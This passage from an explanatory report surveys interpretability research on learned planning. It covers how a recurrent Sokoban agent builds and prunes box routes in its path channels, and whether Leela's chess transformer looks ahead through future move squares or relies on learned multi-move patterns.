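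The baselines reduce this doubt somewhat, since they show that the small probes did not compute the routes themselves from nearby squares. The interventions reduce it more, because adding the probes' weights to the agent's memory led the agent to complete the level by the route those weights described. This should not have happened if the probes had only picked up something that happened to accompany the agent's choices.

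The researchers also tested whether probes for other concepts would do as well. Probes that only had to predict whether the agent would visit a square, or push a box off it, scored slightly higher than those that also had to predict the direction. Predicting direction is harder, so the small difference suggests that the network represents it. Single-square probes did somewhat worse when the researchers reversed the concepts and trained them to predict in which direction the agent would leave a square or a box would arrive on it.

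The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a layer's whole memory, with 10,240 weights each, to predict the agent's action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes that read the board, and the researchers concluded that the agent does not plan in this way. The test rules out only a list that a linear probe can read, but it shows that the method can return a negative answer. The network stores something closer to a map with arrows, which shows where each box should go but often not which box the agent will move first.

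The method tests only for concepts that researchers thought to propose, so it may miss others that the network uses. It also assumes that the network stores concepts square by square and in a form that a linear probe can read, so it could miss a plan stored in another form.

Evaluation has the weakest support of the three parts of the definition. The evidence that the agent forms routes and acts on them comes from thousands of test positions and hundreds of edited levels, but the evidence that it judges them comes mostly from watching arrows change in chosen examples. A network could produce many of the same pictures by erasing any route that ran into an obstacle, without comparing routes. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the weights that extend and erase the arrows, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did for a similar agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension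 Kernels*.

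## How does the Sokoban network build its plan?

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the weights of the DRC(3,3) that paced in circles to find out how routes grow and disappear. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already used probes to read a plan about 50 steps ahead in this network. According to the researchers' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, it has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the early language model GPT-2 small. Its small size made it practical to inspect by hand.

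### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, like a map of the board, and the three layers have 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues watched each channel while the agent played, guessed what it represented and then tested the guess.

In 20 channels, a strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box from that square in one particular direction. Ten channels do the same for the agent's steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. A plan to push a box right twice and then down consists of strong activations in a "right" channel on the first two squares and in a "down" channel on the third.

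One set of arrows could not represent two boxes that cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network therefore has short-term channels, which are accurate for about the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover roughly steps 10 to 50. Until the first box has crossed, its direction in the short-term channels blocks the second box's direction, which stays in a long-term channel. After the crossing, this blocking stops and the second direction moves into a short-term channel.

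Other parts of the network turn the routes into actions. The agent-movement channels copy each box's route, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand, and extend paths from the agent to the box. Four other channels pick out the next move at the agent's square, and another four spread that move across the whole board, where the final layers read it.

### How a route grows

The weights that process the image of the board start the routes. They detect boxes and targets a few squares away and activate squares that lead away from a box or into a target.

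Convolution kernels then extend these short segments. These are the small grids of weights, here 3 × 3, with which each layer updates a square from its surroundings. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the activation of a "right" channel and *d*(*x*, *y*) that of a "down" channel, with *x* counted to the right and *y* downwards. If we leave out the network's gates and nonlinear functions, one update looks roughly like this:

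*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *a* · *r*(*x* − 1, *y*) + *b* · *r*(*x* + 1, *y*) + *c* · *d*(*x*, *y* − 1) − *o*(*x*, *y*).

The first term extends a route forwards, because a box pushed right onto the next square can continue in the same direction. The second extends a route backwards from the target. The third lets a box that arrives from above turn right. The turning weight *c* is smaller than *a* and *b*, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. The last term, *o*, stops routes at walls, at targets and beside boxes.

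Suppose a box stands at A1 and its target is at D4, with open floor around them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box: → or ↓ | → | → | ↓ |
| **2** | ↓ | | | ↓ |
| **3** | ↓ | | | ↓ |
| **4** | → | → | → | target |

At the start, A1 holds both "right" and "down". C4 holds "right" and D3 holds "down", because one push from either square would put the box on the target. After one update, the segments from the box have reached B1 and A2, and the segments from the target have reached B4 and D2. After the second update, the segments from the box have reached C1 and A3, and those from the target have reached A4 and D1. A box pushed down from A3 would land on A4, where "right" is active, so the two halves of that route now connect. The halves of the other route connect at D1, so both routes are now complete, with six pushes each.

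The agent can't push the box in both directions, and the network resolves this conflict at A1. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the stronger channel weakens the other, which then inhibits it less. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. They built a level with two equally good routes like these, and "down" won by the end of the agent's second step because the weights slightly favour it. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

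A kernel extends a route by only one square at a time, but the network has several channels for each direction in different layers, so a route can grow by several squares in one step. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this in other recurrent Sokoban networks. At first, probes decoded a more complete plan from a four-layer network than from a two-layer network. The two-layer network caught up over the next few steps, and the two networks solved nearly the same share of levels.

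### How the network abandons a dead end

The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, by a researcher at FAR AI, the organisation behind the Sokoban work, describes a simpler network that solves mazes. Judging from pictures of its output, the network spreads positive values from the start and the goal and negative values from the dead ends until only the connecting path remains positive.

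The kernels that extend a route in the Sokoban network can also erase it by spreading negative values. If there were a wall at C1 in the example, the stop signal would make the "right" activation there negative. The backward term in the equation would carry this negative value to B1 and then to A1, where it would weaken "right" and leave "down" stronger.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20 × 20 level. A route growing back from the target reached a square where it could continue up or turn. It continued up because the weights favour straight extension, then hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. Negative values spread back to the fork, and the route turned there and connected with the route from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network drew a route through the wall.

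They repeated this intervention at moments from 512 levels when part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers note that short-term channels also contain negative values for other reasons, such as competition between directions, and they did not filter these cases out. The test therefore supports this explanation of backtracking much better for distant moves than for imminent ones.

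### How much of the network does this explain?

To test their channel labels, the researchers edited activations at 10,000 moments of play and tried to change the agent's next action. They compared the results with those of edits based on the earlier probes for the same network.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
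| Both | 88.1% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next-move channels covering the board | 99.7% |
| Box movement, using probes | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using probes | 20.7% |

The next-move channels feed almost directly into the output, so their high scores are the least informative. The box-movement result matters more because it shows that changing a route usually changes what the agent does. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but the researchers also included moments when it was, which lowered these channels' score.

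Another test removed what the path channels had stored over earlier steps by replacing their contents with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most, but not all, of the long-term information the agent needs.

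The researchers got a rough measure of how much of the network their account explains by trying to reconstruct each channel's activations from the visible board and the agent's later moves. The percentages above don't measure this. For the box-movement channels, the reconstructed and real activations had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.21 when the researchers used only the board. For the agent-movement channels, it was 0.51, compared with 0.13. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 44% of the variation. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because the channels also hold routes the agent rejects, which don't appear in a record of its moves.

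### Is there a transition model or a value estimate?

A transition model specifies which state follows from each action. The extension kernels provide part of one by encoding where a box will be after a push, and the stop signals rule out pushes into walls. But a state in Sokoban includes the positions of the agent and every box, and the network handles each box separately. A full transition model would also have to represent how one push changes what the agent can do with the other boxes.

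Taufeeque and colleagues narrowed this claim between versions. Their June 2025 abstract describes the kernels as forming "a transition model", while the abstract published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 calls them "part of a learned transition model". The earlier abstract also compares the mechanisms to classic bidirectional search, while the later one refers to a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm".

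The claim about value changed more. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state or action. The first version of the paper had "value function" in its title and argued that the strength of the path-channel activations is analogous to one, because it determines when the network abandons a route and which route survives. The published title and abstract do not mention a value function, and in the slides it is only "sort of a value function".

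An experiment in the first version shows why the weaker wording is better. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two nearly finished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The longer route won when each had two squares left to fill in, but the shorter one won when the longer had three left and the shorter had two. Because the agent loses points for every step, an accurate estimate of reward would favour the shorter route both times. The network usually picks short routes because they tend to connect first, and the researchers conclude that the path channels don't encode length at all.

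This partly settles whether the agent evaluates its plans, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. When two routes would both work, they compete and one suppresses the other, so the network does more than erase blocked routes. But the competition depends on how strongly each route is active at a shared square, which is a poor guide to how good its outcome would be. The first version also presented the network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. That claim is still in the slides but not in the published abstract.

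### How this differs from textbook search

Textbook bidirectional search keeps two collections of states, one growing from the start and one from the goal, and stops when they meet. If every state allows four moves and the solution takes six moves, a search from one end may have to check 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 sequences. Two searches of three moves each need only 2 × 4<sup>3</sup> = 128. The search uses a heuristic to decide which state to expand next.

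The Sokoban network stores directions on squares rather than whole states, so its memory does not grow with the length of a route. But neighbouring squares can hold directions that belong to different plans, and the network has to suppress the inconsistent ones. Each layer also has its own version of the plan.

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a conventional Sokoban program that contrasts clearly with the DRC. The program used a perfect simulator of the game to try out sequences of moves. A separate network, trained on 100 million examples, estimated the value of the final board of each sequence, and the program chose the first move that led to the highest value. The account of the DRC includes no simulated future boards and no separate score for each one. The DRC does generate continuations and choose among them, as the definition of search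 requires, but its evaluation of them is rudimentary.

### What is still unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and they list several things it doesn't explain:

- The agent sometimes pushes one box, then another, then returns to the first to save walking, and the account does not explain how it decides when to switch.
- Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen route for no apparent reason.
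- Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when these are at most 10 to 15 squares apart.
- The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and some of them seem to matter on harder levels.

The individual weights are also less orderly than the account suggests. The clear extension patterns are averages over many kernels, and most of the individual "down" kernels the researchers display do not show the ideal pattern. The first version analysed a single trained DRC(3,3). The researchers were fairly confident that other copies would learn the same algorithm, but thought a transformer or a ResNet might learn a different one.

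### What the weights add to the probes

The weights show how the network's state changes from one moment to the next, whereas a probe shows which route it represents at a particular moment. Because the same kernels operate on every board, explaining how they work also helps predict what should happen on untested boards. The researchers had to do much of this analysis by hand. They also tried automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, but neither worked well on this network.

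The researchers used this account to repair a failure. The network's final layers fit only 10 × 10 boards, so they replaced them with a probe for the next action to test larger ones. The network solved the 20 × 20 level with the dead end but failed on 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 versions. Activations in the path channels faded as a route grew and could not extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the memory by 1.2 let the routes grow further, and the network then solved the 40 × 40 version. It also solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, whereas before it had failed above 15 × 15.

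Scaling other sets of weights worked less well, so the diagnosis helped locate a repair but did not fully determine it. When the repair used a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack.

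## Does Leela's chess network take future moves into account?

Leela's chess network takes future moves into account in some difficult positions. Using a selected set of tactical puzzles, Jenner and colleagues found that its choice of move can depend on information about the move it will make on its next turn. They found where Leela stores this information and how some of it travels through the network, but not the whole procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected a Sokoban network by hand, but Jenner and colleagues did not attempt a similar account of the weights of Leela, which has about 109 million parameters, roughly 85 times as many.

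### The network without its search program

The researchers studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. For each square of the board, the network holds a list of 768 numbers, which each layer updates. The input gives the piece on each square and a few other facts, such as castling rights. It always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn separate rules for White and Black.

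Leela scores a move by combining the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Anything the network computes elsewhere on the board must reach one of these squares to affect the move's score. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that Leela also represents future moves on the squares those moves involve.

The researchers switched off the search program and changed the network slightly. The original version receives the last eight board positions, and its output sometimes depended on the older ones for reasons the researchers could not explain. They also wanted to alter positions automatically, and inventing a matching history for each altered board would have been difficult. They therefore trained Leela further until it behaved the same without any history. The new version played as well as the original. The attention heads they had already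 interpreted seemed to have the same functions as before, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

### Which puzzles they used

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each puzzle has only one winning move and comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply. Every line has at least three moves.

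Early experiments on tactical puzzles gave noisy results, and the effects were often small. Jenner and colleagues suspected that many of the puzzles were easy to solve by matching patterns. They therefore brought in a much weaker chess network, with only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- the weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line;
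- Leela gave at least 50% probability to every one of those moves;
- the weak network gave at least 50% probability to the opponent's reply.

The 10% limit removed easy puzzles. The researchers required Leela to solve the puzzle because they needed to know which future move to look for. If Leela failed, it might have been following any of many wrong lines. The condition on the opponent's reply served a similar purpose. If the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose.

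About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results. But they decided to filter out easy puzzles after seeing weak results on a broader set. The reported averages therefore come from positions where look-ahead should be unusually easy to detect, and they provide little evidence of how often Leela relies on it in a normal game.

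### A knight sacrifice

In the researchers' running example, White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. The king has no safe square, so Black has to take the knight with a pawn. This opens the file in front of the king, and White moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate.

The knight move looks like a mistake to a player who sees only that a pawn can take the knight. It is good because the rook can move to h4 two moves later. If Leela looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about that rook move.

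### Why the altered position matters

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They overwrote the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from an altered position, and measured the fall in the correct move's log odds,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability Leela gives to the move. A fall of 1.5, for example, takes a probability of 50% down to 18%.

The result depends heavily on the altered position. When the researchers used a different, randomly chosen puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important, because the two boards had little in common. Small changes can also mislead. Adding an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the player's piece will land makes the correct move obviously worse, and adding an enemy queen that the player can take makes another move better. Either change would alter Leela's choice, but a simple heuristic could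 respond to it just as well.

The researchers wanted changes to a position that matter only to a player who looks further ahead. To find them automatically, they generated a few hundred versions of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a version only if Leela's probability for the correct move fell below 10% while the weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. They also discarded versions that made the position much better for the player. Of the rest, they picked the one that changed the weak network's preferences least.

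In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. A piece on h6 blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice no longer works. The knight move itself is unchanged, and White can find the problem only by considering the position after the rook reaches h4.

### Patching one square at a time

Three squares stood out when the researchers patched this puzzle, each at a different depth in the network.

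| Square | Its role in the puzzle | Where patching it had the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| h6 | the altered square | early layers |
| h4 | where the rook lands on the third move | middle layers |
| g6 | where the knight lands on the first move | late layers |

The researchers expected the effects at h6 and g6. At the start of the forward pass, the two boards differ only at h6. At the end, Leela scores the knight move partly from the activations at g6. The network's design gives no such reason for h4 to matter. The rook is still on d4, and the move Leela has to choose does not involve h4. The activations at h4 differ between the two runs only because earlier layers have carried some effect of the change at h6 to h4. Overwriting the h4 activations made Leela much less likely to sacrifice the knight.

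The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

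This comparison is demanding because the researchers chose the other square after seeing which had the largest effect, whereas the line of play had already determined the third move's landing square. Some squares are bound to matter for ordinary reasons, such as being next to a king, and any of them could have been chosen if its effect was the largest. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner argued that the third move's landing square probably matters because of the future move and not because it happens to be important for some heuristic.

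The researchers could not fully explain why other squares in the line mattered less. Patching the square where the opponent's reply would land had little effect unless the player's first move landed there too. The reply may have been too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or perhaps hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move look worse. If Leela did not detect that the pawn could take the knight, for instance, nothing would count against moving the knight to g6. The squares that pieces leave also mattered less than the squares they land on, and the researchers don't know why.

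### The head that connects the two moves

Information at h4 can raise the score of the knight move only if attention heads carry it to g6 or to the square the knight leaves. Each of Leela's heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, and each weight controls how much information passes from one square to the other.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, L12H12, the twelfth head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time".

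They then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass, so removing one at random should hardly affect the output. The head's position in the network also fits the patching results. The third move's landing square mattered most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's landing square mattered more after layer 12.

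But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route for information about the third move to reach the first. The researchers think other heads may have a similar function.

L12H12 also seems to be specialised for puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square. In the knight puzzle, for example, the player's knight and the opponent's pawn both land on g6. Such puzzles made up 83% of the filtered set, compared with 47% before filtering, largely because the filters favoured sacrifices. Almost all the effects were weaker in puzzles where the squares differed, though most followed the same pattern. The exception was L12H12, where removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage in those puzzles than removing the single weight between the two moves.

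Cruz used the same network and puzzles, also studied look-ahead over longer lines, and found a similar dependence. L12H12 was the most important head when the first two moves landed on the same square and the third landed elsewhere. When the first two moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 therefore seems to be part of how Leela handles sacrifices and other immediate captures. The evidence that the third move's landing square matters covers a wider range of positions, but researchers know less about how Leela uses that square when there is no capture.

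### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

Leela also has to compute the effects of a future move. Jenner and colleagues noticed that many attention heads pass information mainly between squares that a particular chess piece could move between. A "knight head", for example, mainly links squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting random positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360 heads. They suspect that Leela handles queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads. They left out kings and pawns, which were harder to study.

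Such heads would help Leela recognise threats already on the board. The researchers hypothesised that Leela also uses them to work out what a piece could do after a future move. In the knight puzzle, rook heads could determine what a rook would attack from h4 before the rook moves there.

To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads that matched the piece making that move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking the rook heads at h4, except for each head's connection from h4 back to d4, where the rook starts. Leela could then still represent the move, but should have had trouble working out its consequences.

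The researchers ran this experiment only on puzzles that continued past the third move, so that there would be further consequences to consider. The knight puzzle ends in checkmate on the third move, so it illustrates the method but was not one of the test cases.

In 60% of the test puzzles, the intervention reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other piece types, or the matching heads at a random square, had little effect. The size of the main effect is not very surprising, because the researchers blocked many connections from a square they already knew to be important. The difference between piece types is more informative, because a heuristic based only on the present board would be unlikely to depend on how a rook moves from a square where no rook stands. But these heads probably also do simpler jobs, and the intervention may have disrupted some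 of those too.

### Reading the next move with a probe

Patching shows that the activations at h4 matter, but not that they represent the rook's move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict the destination square of the third move.

They modelled the probe on L12H12, which often connects the two landing squares. The probe is told where the first move lands, which researchers can read from Leela's output, and it gives every square *y* on the board a score. For the knight puzzle, leaving out a constant, the score is

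score(*y*) = (*U h<sub>y</sub>*) · (*V h*<sub>g6</sub>),

where *h<sub>y</sub>* is the list of activations at square *y*, and *h*<sub>g6</sub> is the list at g6. The matrices *U* and *V*, which the probe learns, each reduce a list of 768 numbers to 32. The score is high when the two shorter lists match well, and the square with the highest score is the prediction. A correct probe would choose h4. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

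The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly increased from layer to layer and peaked after layer 12, where the probe found the third move's landing square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. That is still better than guessing among 64 squares, which would succeed less than 2% of the time, perhaps because the probe could use information about the pieces or because some landing squares are more common than others.

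The comparison with the random network shows that the probe relies on something Leela learned in training, but not that Leela represents the third move itself. A trained network probably also represents which pieces are under attack and which can't safely move, and a probe might infer the third move from this. The puzzles make this easier because their lines are nearly forced. Jenner told Filan that he would have been "pretty worried" about drawing conclusions about the mechanism if the probe had been the only evidence.

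The interventions show that particular activations and connections affect Leela's choice, but linking them to a future move takes some interpretation. The case for look-ahead is convincing mainly because the probe and the interventions point to the same squares.

Bush and colleagues combined probing with intervention by adding their probes' weights to the Sokoban agent's memory, and the agent took the route they had chosen. Jenner told Filan that his team had tried something similar with Leela, subtracting the probe's direction from its activations. This often damaged Leela's play, but other changes to the activations had similarly large effects. The team had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a particular different move. Their interventions therefore show that disrupting information about a future move can stop Leela from finding the right move, but not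 that inserting a different future move can redirect its play.

### How consistent the effects were

The average effect of the interventions was large, but it varied a good deal between puzzles. Even after filtering, the interventions had no visible effect on some puzzles. Jenner said his team had looked at a number of these and could find reasonable explanations for many, but acknowledged that this might not persuade other people. When an intervention did have an effect, it was often large, reducing the probability of the correct move from 50% or 60% to 10% or less.

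The researchers also checked whether their results depended on Leela's policy output, which chooses moves. They repeated the patching and ablation experiments using the value output, which estimates the chance of winning and draws on the same 15 layers, and found broadly the same patterns. Another head, L14H3, also became important, but L12H12 mattered as much as before. This suggests that the information about future moves is part of Leela's general assessment of a position and isn't used only to pick a move.

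### Look-ahead in some positions, not a general search

Jenner and colleagues called their results an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the first version of the paper and "clear evidence" in the final version. In both, they limit the claim to certain positions. On their conference poster, they present it as a claim about what transformers can learn to do within one forward pass.

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela searches, because they examined only one line of moves in each puzzle. Jenner says a network could look ahead without searching by following one promising line and, if it turned out badly, falling back on a move that usually seems safe.

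Jenner suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines. He told Filan about an informal test on a few positions where either of two first moves would lead to checkmate. Disturbing one move left Leela's estimate of its chances high, but disturbing both lowered it by more than the separate effects would suggest. The team did not publish this test, partly because they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles.

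The order in which Leela reasons is also unknown. It might represent an attractive checkmate first and then look for a move that prepares it, or it might start with possible first moves and evaluate what could follow each. The experiments are consistent with both. They also don't show how general the procedure is, since Leela might have learned many patterns that each span several moves.

### What the filters leave out

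The filters limit how far the result applies. The puzzles were difficult, tactical and nearly forced, and sacrifices were more common than in the original set. In a discussion of the work, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed "much less prevalent in random states", though he based this on informal observation. Much of Leela's strength comes from playing well in ordinary positions, where small advantages build up over a game. Jenner later told Filan that Leela probably always looks ahead to some extent, but that heuristics often determine the move, so removing the look-ahead makes no difference. The published experiments don't show whether this is right or whether Leela looks ahead only in certain positions.

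The original puzzles were also limited to ones Leela solved, so the evidence for look-ahead might appear only when Leela gets the answer right. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests this on the same network by converting the activations after each layer into a move, as if the network had stopped there. It reports 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gives the correct move but the final output does not. These puzzles met the same filtering conditions as the originals, except that Leela's first move was wrong.

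All the main signs of look-ahead reappeared. The third move's landing square was unusually important, the connection in L12H12 affected the correct move's probability, and probes could predict the third move. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, which the researchers attribute to the correct move's lower initial probability. The original findings therefore don't depend on choosing puzzles that Leela answers correctly. But in all of these puzzles, Leela had found the right move at some layer, and it also found the later moves once the correct earlier ones had been played. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about puzzles that Leela never comes close to solving, where any look-ahead might follow a wrong line or be absent.

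## Is Leela's look-ahead a search or a set of learned patterns?

Leela might choose a knight sacrifice by working through the moves that follow it, or by recognising from many similar sacrifices in its training that this one will work. Experiments show that Leela's choice can depend on activations at the square where a later move will land. This result fits both explanations, because a network that only recognises familiar combinations would also need information about that square.

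### Recognising a combination

A commenter on the post in which Jenner and colleagues presented their work argued that Leela could be recognizing learned patterns, using the post's own example of a knight sacrifice on g6 that prepares a rook checkmate on h4. A network could first learn that this move is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first, it would also play the move in positions where it fails. Further training would teach it the exceptions, such as when Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2 that guards h4. After learning enough exceptions, the network would handle this sacrifice reliably without going through the moves in order.

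The commenter calls this "multi-move pattern recognition", and it could explain all the main results. The rule depends on whether the rook can use h4, so disrupting the activations there would make the rule fail. Attention heads that follow a rook's moves would help check the rule's conditions, and another head could carry the answer to g6, where Leela scores the knight move. A probe could find the rook's destination because the rule had already identified that square. The commenter argues that patching and probing show that the information is present in the network, but not how the network arrived at it.

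On this view, look-ahead is distinctive because a network that predicts moves and assesses the position they lead to could find a combination that never occurred in training. If the network relied on patterns instead, it would have to learn each one, with its exceptions, from examples. If no piece had ever blocked this checkmate in the training games, such a network would keep playing the sacrifice even when a bishop could return to h6 to block the mate.

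Jenner replied that he saw no sharp boundary. A network could learn the rule for these exact squares, for their mirror image as well, or for any capture on g6 when the h7 pawn can't safely recapture. Each version is more general than the last, and he guessed that Leela was somewhere in the middle. He added that the same attention heads seemed to help with future moves in many kinds of positions. The commenter answered that both kinds of network would have general circuits for how pieces move.

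They also meant different things by look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela uses information about a future move. A learned pattern that marks h4 because a rook will need to move there would fit that claim without being a search.

### A test with composed chess problems

The commenter later tested Leela on problems invented by chess composers, using both its move output and its value output. If Leela chooses the first move of a checkmate because it has computed the rest, its value output should also show that White is winning. If it chooses the move only because the move looks promising, the value output could stay moderate.

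Composed problems are useful because they are unlike ordinary games and usually have solutions that are hard to guess. The commenter collected 193,704 of them from the website of a German chess problem association and checked the solutions with a conventional engine, which left 54,424 with normal rules. In many of these, White was winning easily and only had to find the fastest checkmate, which Leela's training did not teach it to do. The commenter therefore kept the 1,895 problems with only one winning move, of which 1,274 were checkmates in fewer than ten moves. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half the problems.

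| Measure | What calculation would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checkmates solved | lower for longer checkmates | generally higher for longer ones |
| Estimated chance of winning in solved checkmates | high, but lower for longer ones | about 40% at every length |
| Difference between solved and unsolved checkmates | large | about 40% compared with 30% |
| Estimated chance of winning when White is far behind in material | high once Leela has found the win | close to zero, even in solved problems |

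The commenter concluded that Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition. The results could also fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps, but the commenter thought they ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill.

The result on length is the weakest part of this argument. The commenter suggested that short problems have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to be clever. If so, the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of surprise.

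Jenner's main objection was that the problems were too hard. He suspected that Leela often chose the right first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural for reasons unrelated to the solution. His team used a filter for easy puzzles to avoid such cases. The commenter had considered a similar filter but expected critics to say that it selected puzzles that such networks are bad at. Jenner agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength. He also expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns, but he did not think the test ruled out a larger role for look-ahead.

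A later analysis in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* makes the value results easier to interpret. The value output should roughly follow the equation

*V*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *π*(*m*) *V*(*s<sub>m</sub>*),

where *π*(*m*) is the probability Leela gives to move *m*, and *V*(*s<sub>m</sub>*) is the value of the position after that move, from the same player's side. Suppose Leela gives 45% probability to the winning move, estimates a 90% chance of winning after it, and expects to lose after every other move. The value output should then be about 40%, even though Leela prefers the winning move and evaluates its result correctly.

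The equation held approximately. In the 8,648 puzzles that Leela solved at an intermediate layer but got wrong in the end, the value output gave an average winning chance of 21.6%, and the equation predicted 23.0%. In 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, the value output averaged 63.0%. The difference between the two groups' averages is much larger than for composed problems, though choosing the groups by whether Leela found the winning move would itself create a difference.

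A value of 40% is therefore compatible with some look-ahead. But it is hard to reconcile with a search that has found a forced win, since we would expect such a search to leave little probability on other moves.

### Later moves in longer lines

Cruz extended the original experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth. For the longest lines, he collected about 2,200 puzzles and relaxed the limit on how easy they could be, allowing the weak network to give the correct first move up to 20% probability.

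Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. Patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe found that square only slightly more accurately in Leela than in a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of what Leela can take into account.

The size of the effect depended on where pieces landed. To study this, Cruz numbered the landing squares in order of appearance. In the group 11223, for example, the first two moves land on one square, the next two on another, and the fifth on a third.

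| Group | Relation between the third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | the opponent captures on the player's square, and the player then moves elsewhere | strong |
| 11234 | all three land on different squares | moderate |
| 11233 | the player captures on the square the opponent has just moved to | barely visible |

The same order appeared for the third move and, less consistently, for the seventh. L12H12, the head that links the third move to the first in many sacrifices, also carried information from the fifth move's square in some groups. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela learned a mechanism it can use at several distances, instead of a separate rule for each. These results are evidence against a set of completely unrelated patterns, but a pattern for "a sacrifice followed by a move elsewhere" could apply at several points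 in a line.

Other results suggest specialisation. L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, mattered more in the rest. When the first three moves all landed on one square, patching identified two other heads, although cutting their connections between the move squares had little effect. The overall scheme also had exceptions. In group 12334, for instance, Cruz expected L12H12 to carry information mainly from the fifth move, but the information came from the third. He says he can't determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

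### Two lines at once

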